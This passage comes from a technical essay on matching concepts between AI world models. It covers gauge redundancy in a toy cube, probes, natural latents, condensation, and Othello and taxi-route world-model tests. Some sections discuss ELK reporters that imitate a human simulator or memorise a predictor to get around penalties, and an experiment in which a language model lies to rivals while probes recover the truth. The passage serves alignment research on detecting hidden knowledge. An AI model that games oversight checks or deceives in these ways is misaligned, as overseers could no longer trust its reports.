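| XOR of the four top edges | 1 (odd) | 1 (odd) |
| Answer from "read DA" | 1 (odd) | 0 (even) |

Flipping corners A and E turns the first setting into the second without changing any face parity, but the shortcut now gives the wrong answer. DA is always 0 in the second gauge, so the shortcut always gives an even top face, which is wrong in the 16 states where that face is odd. If the model used all the settings in each orbit equally often, the shortcut would be right half the time.

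More labels from the first gauge would not help, because the shortcut already fits all 32 states. Adding up the weights of all the pointers that fit the labels doesn't help either. The first gauge sets seven edges to 0, so including any of them in an XOR with DA leaves the result unchanged, and 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 XOR pointers fit. Of these, only the XOR of the four top edges is correct in every gauge, because an XOR is invariant only if its edges form closed loops, and the top face is the only loop that DA can form with those seven edges. At four bits per edge, this pointer has about 1/6,300 of the combined weight of the 128.

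Equivalent world models support the same theory, so their weights add up in its favour. But the 128 pointers agree only while the gauge stays the same, so in other gauges most of their combined weight supports wrong answers.

The shortcut exists because the model follows a gauge-fixing rule, which lets a program avoid storing conventional bits but also makes it easier to choose the wrong pointer. If the training data included all 4,096 edge settings, "read DA" would match only half of the labels and the search would reject it.

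### Making the pointer independent of the gauge

One remedy is to accept only invariant pointers. For an XOR pointer on the cube, we can check invariance by flipping each corner in turn. The pointer passes if it uses an even number of the edges at every corner. The XOR of the four top edges passes because it uses two edges at each top corner and none at the bottom corners. The shortcut fails because it uses an odd number of edges at A and D.

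But the shortcut passes at the other six corners, so a tester who knew about only those six flips would accept it. A tester who wrongly treated every edge bit as arbitrary would reject every pointer except constant ones. A pointer more complicated than an XOR can pass the test in one state and fail in another, so the number of tests also grows.

Another remedy is to restore the first gauge before reading the model. A program can flip corners until the seven edges are 0 and then read DA. This pointer is correct in every gauge, and it takes only the shortcut's four bits plus the code for the gauge-fixing rule.

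Averaging over orbits works if we apply it to the training examples, by making random corner flips in each labelled state while keeping its label. Each of the 127 wrong XOR pointers then disagrees with a label half the time, so after 14 such examples, the chance that any wrong pointer still fits every label is below 1%. Averaging the shortcut's answers over all 128 settings in an orbit doesn't work, because the result is always 1/2, which is invariant but useless.

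One can also use the same random flips to test a pointer after training. A wrong XOR pointer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten of them. All these methods require knowing which changes are conventional. We know this for the cube because we built the model, but someone has to find it out for a learned model, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs always give the same output.

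Invariance also doesn't guarantee that a pointer is correct. The human simulator reads only the actions and the predicted video, which don't depend on the gauge, so it passes every invariance test. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising reporters that work with many different predictors, since the human simulator still works after any internal change that doesn't affect the video, while a direct translator depends on details such as whether two particular variables are equal. Among gauges of the same model, this penalty would have the wrong effect, because the XOR of the four top edges works in all of them and would be penalised more than the shortcut.

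A good pointer should therefore be unaffected by changes of convention but sensitive to changes in what the model represents. A penalty that treats all internal changes alike cannot make this distinction. Christiano and colleagues also found that a reporter could get around their proposal by memorising what the predictor looks like, behaving like the human simulator when it recognises that predictor, and giving nonsense answers otherwise.

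The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the related idea of rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a source of random numbers to pick a possible world consistent with the video. An edge bit on the cube could be such a source, because it changes with the gauge but gives no information about the world by itself.

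### Probes on trained networks

Researchers look for concepts in neural networks with probes, small models trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. The most common kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of that activity. Jayabahu (2026) shows in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that a linear probe can fail in much the same way as the shortcut on the cube.

In Jayabahu's experiment, a language model receives a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be tracking either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite.

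The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random example with a true bit of 1 above a random example with a true bit of 0. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking scores 0. One version of the model Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals in every test. Probes trained only on its conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. A researcher who saw only the first result might conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth, even though probes could still read the bit from its activity.

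The second kind of probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two labels. Because the prompt stated the bit, the probe may also have been reading a stored copy of it.

Another experiment varied the instruction given to Llama-3.1-8B. Jayabahu trained one probe on a reference instruction, kept it fixed, and trained new probes for 14 other instructions. For one of these, the fixed probe and the new one both classified every held-out ally example correctly, but on the same rival examples the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the new one 0.080. As with the 128 pointers on the cube, matching every label didn't determine what the probe would do on other examples.

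Unlike the edges of the cube, the truth and the prescribed answer are different facts about the world, so perfect aliasing isn't gauge-like redundancy. Perfect aliasing can also occur in the cube. If every training state has four even side faces, the top and bottom faces must match, because the number of odd faces is always even. A pointer to the bottom face then fits every label for the top face and is also invariant. To expose the mistaken pointer, we need a labelled state in which the two faces differ, just as Jayabahu needed labelled conversations with rivals.

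Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, study a true redundancy, the choice of coordinates for a network's activity. They prove, under some technical conditions, that if two networks always give the same output scores through a linear final step, their activity just before that step differs only by an invertible affine map, such as a rotation or stretch combined with a shift. They let a probe change with the coordinates, but want the family of probes to include the translated version of each probe for every such map. Among families with a limited number of adjustable coefficients, only polynomials up to a fixed degree meet this requirement.

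In one of their tests, a quadratic probe they translated this way gave the same answers after the change of coordinates. A probe restricted to the 50 terms that had mattered most in the old coordinates did much worse than always guessing the average. On the cube, translating the probe corresponds to reading AB instead of DA in the second gauge, which is correct but requires knowing how the gauge changed. Lee and Kondor's theorem concerns the last step of a network, and they caution that the symmetries of earlier layers may be different or only approximate.

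They also show that a linear probe can't recognise whether two independent bits are equal, which is an XOR problem. The linear probe was right 50.1% of the time, and a quadratic probe was right 100% of the time. On the cube, a linear probe would therefore do perfectly in the first gauge but no better than chance across all 4,096 settings, where the answer depends on four independent bits. A researcher who tried only linear probes across all the settings might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the top face.

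Allowing more complicated probes creates the opposite problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the maps between a network's internal activity and an algorithm's steps can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In an experiment on a language task, they found perfect matches even for untrained networks with random weights.

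Some limit on complexity is therefore necessary, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set it. On the cube, a limit of one edge would allow the shortcut but rule out the correct pointer. With no limit, a pointer could be a table that lists an answer for each of the 4,096 settings, and there would be a table to fit any set of labels.

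## Which concepts can be translated between differently built models?

If pointers can be as complicated as we like, we can find any concept in any network. We can limit the concepts instead of the pointers by looking only for variables that every model with the same predictions must contain in some form. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves which variables these are for a broad class of models.

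Their two learners, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, such as two patches of a photograph of a bicycle. Each learner explains the observations with latents, which are hidden variables in the learner's own model. The theorem uses three conditions:

- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob give every combination of X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> the same probability.
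- Mediation: once we know the latent, X<sub>1</sub> tells us nothing more about X<sub>2</sub>. The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls in this way.
- Recoverability: X<sub>1</sub> alone determines the latent, and so does X<sub>2</sub>. The colour of the bicycle is recoverable if both patches show some of its paint. (Wentworth and Lorell call this condition redundancy.)

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and recoverability. The paper's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can measure it in any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives us no information about the state of a distant chunk.

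### Why a mediator determines whatever is recoverable

The central theorem is that if Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is recoverable from each part, then Λ determines Λ′. This holds because X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent once the value of Λ is fixed. We can compute Λ′ from X<sub>1</sub> alone or from X<sub>2</sub> alone, and the two answers always match. Independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so Λ′ has a single value for each value of Λ.

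Real latents satisfy the conditions only approximately. The entropy H(Λ′ | X<sub>1</sub>) measures how many bits of uncertainty about Λ′ remain once we know X<sub>1</sub>, and the mutual information I(X<sub>1</sub>; X<sub>2</sub> | Λ) measures how many bits the two parts still share once we know Λ. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the theorem in this language. One form of the bound is

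$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

A short derivation splits the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ into the part that learning X<sub>1</sub> would remove and the part that would remain. The remaining part is at most H(Λ′ | X<sub>1</sub>). The removed part is the information that X<sub>1</sub> and Λ′ share given Λ. It is at most the information that X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> share given Λ, plus H(Λ′ | X<sub>2</sub>), which is small because X<sub>2</sub> nearly determines Λ′.

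Wentworth and Lorell test the theorem on a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median exactly, while the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about that first median, mostly from coins whose bias is close to 1/2. The paper's version of the bound counts the larger recoverability error twice, so it guarantees only that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Counting the two errors separately, as in the formula above, gives 0.058 bits.

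Neither variable in this example is a natural latent. The bias isn't recoverable, because 1,000 tosses only give an estimate of it. The median doesn't mediate, because even when the median is known, the exact number of heads in one batch is still very informative about the number in the other. By a rough calculation, the two batches share 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only 0.94 of them.

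The theorem on translation follows quickly. If Alice's latent is natural, it is recoverable, and Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. Conversely, suppose Alice wants this guarantee for every latent Bob might use. Bob could use X<sub>1</sub> itself, which trivially mediates between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, so Alice's latent must be a function of X<sub>1</sub>. By the same argument it must be a function of X<sub>2</sub>, so it is recoverable from each. Natural latents are therefore the only ones with this guarantee. A concept without it may still be translatable into a particular Bob's model, but not into every possible one.

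### Why conventions are not natural latents

The paper doesn't discuss gauge-like redundancy, but we can apply its definitions to it. Suppose a variable has different values in two descriptions from the same orbit, and Alice's model gives both descriptions nonzero probability. Both descriptions lead to the same observations, so no observation can reveal the variable's value. The variable can't be recovered from X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub>, so it can't be a natural latent.

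On the cube, let the observables be the six face parities, with all 32 states equally likely. If Alice's model uses all 128 edge settings in each orbit equally often, the face parities give no information about the edge DA, and its recoverability error is one bit. Some Bob must then have a model that doesn't determine DA. The earlier Bob who stores only face parities is an example.

If Alice fixes the gauge, the same edge can be natural. In the first gauge from the previous section, DA always equals the parity of the top face, which is an invariant quantity. Let X<sub>1</sub> be the top face and X<sub>2</sub> the other five. DA can be computed from either part, because the top parity is the XOR of the other five parities, and the two parts are independent given DA. The result still holds approximately if Alice's model occasionally departs from the gauge: if it chooses a random setting from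 the orbit 1% of the time, DA differs from the top parity in 0.5% of cases, and its recoverability error is only about 0.045 bits.

The theorem guarantees that the new model's edges determine the top parity, so a translation exists. But the formula may change with the gauge, so the shortcut "read DA" may no longer work. The theorem doesn't limit the new formula's length or the time needed to compute it, and it doesn't supply the pointer, which still has to be found.

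Most invariant quantities aren't natural latents either. Let X<sub>1</sub> be the three faces that meet at corner A and X<sub>2</sub> the three that meet at the opposite corner, G. Since the number of odd faces is even, the XOR of the first three parities equals the XOR of the other three. Given this shared bit, the two parts are independent and each has four equally likely values, so the bit is an exact natural latent. It is also the parity of the loop of six edges that separates the two groups. For this division, the theorem guarantees a translation for only this one of the cube's five invariant bits. Each of the other four can be determined from only one of the two parts.

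A convention can become a natural latent if people write it down. For example, if a country's map-makers all measure longitude from Greenwich, we can recover that choice from any one of their maps, because each map shows which meridian its maker used. The choice of meridian is then a fact about the maps, though still not about the coastline.

### Which parts, and what they share

Wentworth and Lorell point out that a natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one exists only if some function of X<sub>1</sub> always equals some function of X<sub>2</sub>, and the two parts are independent given this common value. A constant satisfies this when the parts share no information, but it isn't a useful concept. Suppose X<sub>1</sub> is a fair coin toss and X<sub>2</sub> is a copy with a 10% chance of error. The two share 0.53 bits, but only constant functions of them always agree. If we choose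 a constant as the latent, mediation fails by 0.53 bits. If we choose X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it.

Whether a natural latent exists also depends on how we divide the world into parts, and Alice and Bob have to agree on that division. If we treat the cube's six faces as six separate parts, there is no natural latent. Any two faces are independent, so only a constant can be recovered from each, and a constant doesn't account for the constraint that links all six.

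Ordinary concepts have the same difficulty. In the discussion of *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, one participant asks how the theory handles a dog described atom by atom, since a single atom doesn't reveal that it belongs to a dog. Larger chunks might, so we could require only that the concept be recoverable from any sufficiently large sample of the atoms. An objection in the same discussion is that XOR tricks can hide information so that any 2% of the variables reveal it and smaller sets reveal nothing. Such constructions need individual variables with enormous entropy, so limiting the size of each variable might exclude them.

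If we can choose the parts freely, we have the opposite problem. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Math* points out that one could deliberately split almost any set of variables, even unrelated ones, to produce a natural latent. The suggested remedy is to check how much of the original information the split keeps and reject abstractions that cover too little of it. Choosing coordinates raises a related problem. To treat "dog" as a cluster of similar animals, we first need axes for measuring similarity, and a participant in the earlier discussion considers the choice of axes a separate degree of freedom. The hope is that good clusters remain clusters when the axes change.

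The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly on the observables, though it tolerates small errors in the other two conditions. A concept that matters to people may also not be recoverable from the available sensors. If X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are camera pictures that a robber can fake, "the diamond is in the vault" isn't recoverable from either, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the concept people most want to ask about.

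### From noisy latents to exact ones

Many everyday latents satisfy only a weaker form of recoverability. In the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a reader gives the example of a temperature that determines whether a mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, and vice versa, but you still don't know the exact temperature. A latent like this is stochastic. A deterministic latent is one that each part determines, which here is roughly whether the mirror fogs at this temperature, as long as the mirror and your skin change at about the same temperature.

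Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that an approximate stochastic natural latent always implies a deterministic one with comparable error. This would matter because stochastic latents are easier to test for in data, but deterministic ones give the cleaner theory. Their proof, published in August 2025, replaced the original latent with one resampled from a single part of the data. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) reports that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found this step to be wrong, and proves a replacement for the step under a different measure of error.

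That didn't repair the original argument. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes counterexamples in which the resampling step has unbounded error. It also gives numerical evidence for the conjecture itself, and guesses that an automated theorem prover might find a proof within a year or two.

It took seven months. In August 2026 Lorell used language models to construct a new proof, which the proof checker Lean verified. For any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent such that

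$$\text{total deterministic error} \le C \times \text{total stochastic error},$$

where each total adds up the mediation error and the two recoverability errors, and C is the same for all distributions. The first proof had C = 1,771. Contributors have since reduced this to 96, and they have also shown that C can't be lower than about 1.9.

With C at 96, the theorem is of little use in many practical cases. A constant is a deterministic latent, and its total error is the information that the two parts share. The theorem therefore improves on a constant only if the stochastic errors add up to less than 1/96 of that information. Carol's coin doesn't meet this condition. The bias has a stochastic error of about half a bit for each batch, because a second batch improves the estimate of the bias by that much however long the batches are. The total is one bit, so the theorem allows the deterministic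 latent an error of up to 96 bits, but the batches share only 3.9 bits.

A stronger version of the conjecture, in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, is false. In the earlier example of a coin toss and its noisy copy, a latent that reveals X<sub>1</sub> on a random 1% of occasions and is otherwise blank mediates slightly better than a constant, and its recoverability errors are very small. Any deterministic latent other than a constant has recoverability errors that add up to at least 0.47 bits, 100 times the total for the stochastic latent.

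### A version for shortest programs

The theorem has a counterpart for learners with a simplicity prior, which work with programs rather than given probability distributions. The counterpart replaces the random variables with fixed strings x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>, such as records of n different drinks, and the latent is also a string. The machine must produce each x<sub>i</sub> from the latent and a further string φ<sub>i</sub> that supplies the remaining details.

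For mediation, the latent Λ together with all the φ<sub>i</sub> must be within ε bits of the shortest such description of the whole collection. Λ then has to contain whatever two or more of the strings share, since otherwise the description would repeat it. For recoverability, the latent Λ′ together with its own φ′<sub>i</sub> must be within ε′ bits of the shortest description of each x<sub>i</sub> separately. Anything in Λ′ that one of the strings didn't contain would make that string's description too long. The conclusion is that

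$$K(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le O\big(\varepsilon + \varepsilon' + \log K(x)\big),$$

where the left-hand side is the length of the shortest program that computes Λ′ from Λ, and x is the whole collection. If two learners each find a string that meets both conditions, a short program translates either string into the other.

An example given with the theorem is a customer who orders in a foreign bar by pointing at someone else's glass. The customer and the bartender have never compared definitions, but each has sorted the drinks into groups. If the drinks in each group share a natural latent, and the groups share nothing with each other, only one such sorting is possible, so the two people mean nearly the same thing by "one of those".

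The error terms limit how short a concept the theorem can cover. If the collection takes a million bits to describe, the logarithm of that length is about 20, and the O notation omits an unknown constant factor. A concept has to be much longer than this error before the bound guarantees anything, so a single face parity would be too short. Both learners also have to use the same universal machine and the same background knowledge. With different machines, we would have to add the length of a compiler to the error, which is negligible for a concept that takes a million bits but not for one that takes fifty.

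The theorem came without a worked example. One idea is to run a fairly complex program Λ on several long random strings. This works if Λ begins every output with the same irregular pattern of 1,000 bits, because each output then contains the pattern. If Λ instead flips a fixed, irregular selection of the first 1,000 input bits, it is just as complex but isn't a natural latent, because its outputs are as random as its inputs and carry no trace of the selection.

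### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that every part must reveal. Most descriptions of the world also contain information that only a few parts share, or that belongs to just one. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers such cases. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk where clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of them, and the less text the clerk has to fetch in total, the better.

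Suppose the questions are about the weather in three towns. Each town's report gives the regional air pressure (high or low), which is the same for all three towns, and the local wind (east or west). The pressure and the three winds are four independent bits. The table compares how many bits of text a clerk must fetch with how many bits of information the answer contains.

| Question about | Information in the answer | One notebook for everything | One notebook per town | Shared pressure notebook, one wind notebook per town |
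|---|---|---|---|---|
| One town | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Two towns | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Three towns | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Only the last row matters for ordinary compression, and there a single notebook is as good as the shared arrangement. But only the shared arrangement achieves the minimum for every question. *Condensation and Relevance* (Demski, 2026) calls this property local relevance, because a typical question needs only a small part of the stored information.

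In the theory, the notebooks are latents, and the answers are what Eisenstat calls given variables. The conditioned score of a set of questions is the sum of the entropies of all the latents the clerk fetches, each conditioned on the more widely tagged latents above it. The score is conditioned this way because a notebook on fluid mechanics can leave out what the notebook on differential equations already covers. The score is never lower than the entropy of the answers, and the condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set of questions.

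By Eisenstat's objectivity theorem, two perfect condensations of the same given variables agree. The latents in either condensation whose tags include a chosen set of questions together determine the corresponding latents in the other. A more general version bounds the disagreement when the scores are imperfect. The agreement theorem for natural latents is the special case with one latent shared by all the questions and one private latent for each.

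In a perfect condensation, any single answer that a latent contributes to is enough to determine it. A variable that depends on a convention can't meet this condition, for the same reason it can't be a natural latent. So perfect condensation also excludes conventions unless a rule has turned them into invariant quantities.

The cube doesn't have a perfect condensation, however. A latent that contributed to two faces would have to be recoverable from each of them, and since the faces are independent in pairs, it would be a constant. That leaves one notebook per face, with six bits in total for a state that has only five. Demski mentions this kind of failure in general terms and traces it to negative interaction information, which arises when variables are related as a group but not in pairs. We can still compare the scores of the cube's different descriptions:

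| Question about | Information in the answer | Six faces | Edges, first gauge | Edges, no gauge fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top face | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Bottom face | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Four side faces | 4 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| All six faces | 5 | 6 | 5 | 12 |

Each edge has tags for the two faces it borders, and in the first gauge only five edges carry information. The face description is perfect for every set of questions except the last, the whole cube, where it repeats one bit. The gauge-fixed edges are perfect for the whole cube, but a question about the bottom face takes four times as much retrieval as it should, and in a different gauge other faces would need extra retrieval. These descriptions have nearly the same program length, as we saw when comparing ontologies. The faces need less retrieval when people ask about a few faces at a time, and the edges need less when people always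 ask about the whole cube.

This preference is justified only as far as the model of how people use information is accurate. Demski considers the tag system artificial. If visitors asked one question at a time, the shared pressure notebook would have no advantage over a separate notebook for each town. The theory also leaves out the computation needed to produce an answer once the clerk has the notebooks.

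### When latents don't match one to one

Perfect condensation requires every observation to reveal all the latents that contribute to it, which is too strict for most data. In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a looser condition called almost perfect condensation, which limits the size of the model. Once we know the latents above a given latent, a large enough set of the observations it contributes to must nearly determine it, but a single observation doesn't have to. The latents must also be nearly independent, apart from what they share through the latents above them. If the latents of both models also contribute to clearly different sets of observations, they should match one to one. Without this separation, a small group of latents in one model determines each latent in the other. Eisenstat says these theorems are provable, but they don't yet have a published reference.

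A random walk shows why the concepts in two models may not match one to one. Suppose a walker takes 1,000 steps, each one unit to the left or right with equal probability. Alice summarises the walk by its position at step 500, then at steps 250 and 750, and keeps halving the intervals. Bob does the same but cuts each interval slightly off centre, starting at step 480. Both summaries separate the walk correctly, because once we know the position at a cut, the path before it gives us no more information about the path after it.

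Bob has no single variable that corresponds to the position Alice records at step 500. The position he records at step 480 leaves it uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 units. If his finer cuts include steps 496 and 504, those two positions reduce the standard deviation to about 1.4, so one of Alice's variables corresponds to a few of Bob's. The choice of cut points resembles a choice of gauge in that neither learner's is better, but Alice and Bob record different facts about the walk, not the same facts in different conventions.

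Condensation also has a version for strings. Gillen's *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a main program that can look up items in a list of other strings and must print all the observations, each with its location. To score a set of observations, we delete as many strings as possible while the program still prints that set correctly, then add up the lengths of what remains. For a picture of two red squares, the list might contain one string for the idea of a red square, one for each particular square and one for the background colour. The program needs the same three strings to produce a single red pixel as it does to produce the whole square, so the pixel has a poor score while the square's is nearly optimal.

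Gillen also identifies a flaw in the score. Suppose the observations are random bits, 70% of which are 1s. The best description has a main program that records the 70% and a separate string for each bit. But every string takes at least one bit, so the strings for 1,000 observations take at least 1,000 bits, whereas a good code for the whole sequence needs only about 881. The score therefore favours either ignoring the 70% or encoding several observations in one string, which makes questions about single bits harder to answer.

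Gillen thinks Eisenstat has a repair, possibly unfinished, in which the main program assigns probabilities to the other strings and we measure each string by its improbability instead of its length. A 1 would then count as 0.51 bits and a 0 as 1.74, for an average of 0.88. Soares recommended the same change for simplicity priors in general, from counting the length of one description to measuring surprise.

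### Compressing several models together

Natural latents and condensation both start with observables already divided into parts. Another proposal avoids this by starting with several world models, each treated as a black box that turns inputs into predictions. We look for the shortest joint description of all the models as a network of smaller functions, where each model's predictions come from following a path through the network. A function that two models both use is an abstraction they share.

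Suppose the shortest programs for Alice's model and Bob's model are each 500 bits long, but a joint description of both takes only 700 bits. The two models then have about 300 bits in common. If the joint description consists of a 300-bit function h that processes the input, 200 bits that turn h's output into Alice's predictions, and 200 bits that turn it into Bob's, then h is a candidate for a shared concept such as "strawberry".

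Gauge-like redundancy inside a model does not affect this comparison. The edge model and the face model of the cube compute the same function, so they are identical as black boxes. Their shortest joint description is therefore a single program that serves for both, and the method finds no structure in them. It can find concepts only where models partly overlap, because it needs differences between them to show where one concept ends and another begins.

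The encoding of h's output adds another redundancy. If h outputs 1 when there is a strawberry and 0 when there isn't, we can swap the two symbols and have both later functions swap them back. The predictions stay the same, and the joint description becomes only a few bits longer, or possibly shorter, depending on the machine. More generally, h can output its result in any code that the later functions can undo with few extra bits. Joint compression can therefore identify the information two models share, but how that information is encoded remains a convention.

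## How much do trained networks agree on how they represent the world?

The theorems on natural latents, condensation and joint compression describe ideal learners. Experiments on trained networks can show how often actual models differ, and whether they differ in what they represent about the world or only in how they encode it.

### One board, two sets of labels

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the move lists of 20 million games, without giving it the rules or the board. A non-linear probe could read the colour of the disc on each square from the network's activity, but a linear probe could not, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board non-linearly.

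In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs of the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. The table gives each probe's accuracy in its best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
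| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

On average about 46% of the squares are empty during a game, so a probe that found every empty square and guessed the colours of the rest at random would score about 73%. The figure of 75% is only slightly higher.

The labels "black" and "white" describe the same board as "mine" and "yours". Black plays the odd-numbered moves and white the even-numbered ones, so anyone who knows the move number can translate between them. A disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd move or "yours" on an even one. But this translation is an XOR, which a linear probe can't compute.

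This redundancy is gauge-like. If we swap the colours of all the discs and also swap which player moves next, the legal moves stay the same, so each position and its swapped version form an orbit of two. The swap changes each disc's colour but not whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. This invariant ownership was easy to read from the network, but the researchers had been looking for colour, which is a convention.

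Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses these directions. They added the "mine" direction for a square to the network's activity, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on a board where the disc on that square had changed sides. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors over 1,000 test positions, compared with 2.72 when the direction wasn't added. Late in a game, however, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it doesn't rely only on the board to find them.

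*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that the new labels, "mine" and "yours", worked. It explained that they are natural because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. According to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), linear probes on chess networks had likewise succeeded only with these labels. More recent work, such as *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), uses them from the start.

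The network might also have stored the board several times. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested this by training a linear probe that was right 99.4% of the time, deleting the directions that probe used from the network's activity, and training another. The second probe was right 33% of the time, no better than guessing. This rules out a second linear copy in that layer, but not a non-linear one.

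### Do networks treat equivalent histories alike?

A probe's score can depend on the labels even when the network's predictions don't. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by testing only predictions. Two taxis can reach the same corner by different streets, and two sequences of moves can lead to the same Othello board. The possible next moves depend only on the current state, so histories that lead to the same state resemble the descriptions in an orbit.

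Checking whether each predicted move is legal isn't enough to show that a model keeps track of the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A model that ignored the board and chose one of the seven columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They use two better tests:

- The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations from the model after one history and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other, meaning that it gives every step a probability above 1%. A single rejection counts as a failure.
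- The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states. It checks whether the model recognises the continuations that are possible after one but not the other.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. They also tested two Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Nanda and colleagues had previously probed the network trained on synthetic games. The last two columns show the share of routes or games that were valid, first when the network chose every move and then when random legal moves replaced 10% of its choices.

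| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | No detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Random taxi routes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |
| Synthetic Othello | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

Failing the compression test reveals a difference in content, because a network could encode two equivalent histories differently and still pass as long as its predictions matched. Networks failed even where probes had found the right concept. A linear probe could read the current street corner from the shortest-route network 91% of the time, yet that network usually failed the test on two routes to the same corner.

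The test is strict, because a network fails if even one of 30 continuations is rejected. The network trained on random routes scored 100% when the continuations were one step long and 50% when they were complete routes, so some of its failures may come from rare errors. But the errors don't look random. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the network's routes, it contained streets with impossible directions. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

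In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test of how a network learns something new. They gave each state an arbitrary label, trained the network further on a few labelled examples, and checked whether it extended the labels consistently to other histories with the same state. The test depends only on which histories share a state, so changing "black" to "mine" does not affect it.

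A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones, where 1 is perfect. The same architecture without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore did not make the network more likely to use the board in new tasks. The trained network tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves, which loses information because two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones later.

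### Kepler's orbits and Newton's forces

The 2025 paper also tested a transformer on planetary orbits. Vafa and colleagues trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used symbolic regression to find a formula that fit its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One depended on a single mass and not on distance.

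These formulas predict different forces, so they aren't one law written in different conventions. The network may not contain five laws either, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions are inaccurate, and that formula may partly describe the errors. But the method can work, since it recovered Newton's law in every sample from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

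Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions, which was to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins and give each bin its own random starting code. The network therefore had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to past positions during training so that the network learned to correct small errors. In a simpler setting with one planet and a fixed sun, they varied the number of past positions the network could use.

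| Quantity a linear probe looks for | R² with 2 past positions | R² with 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the elliptical orbit | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

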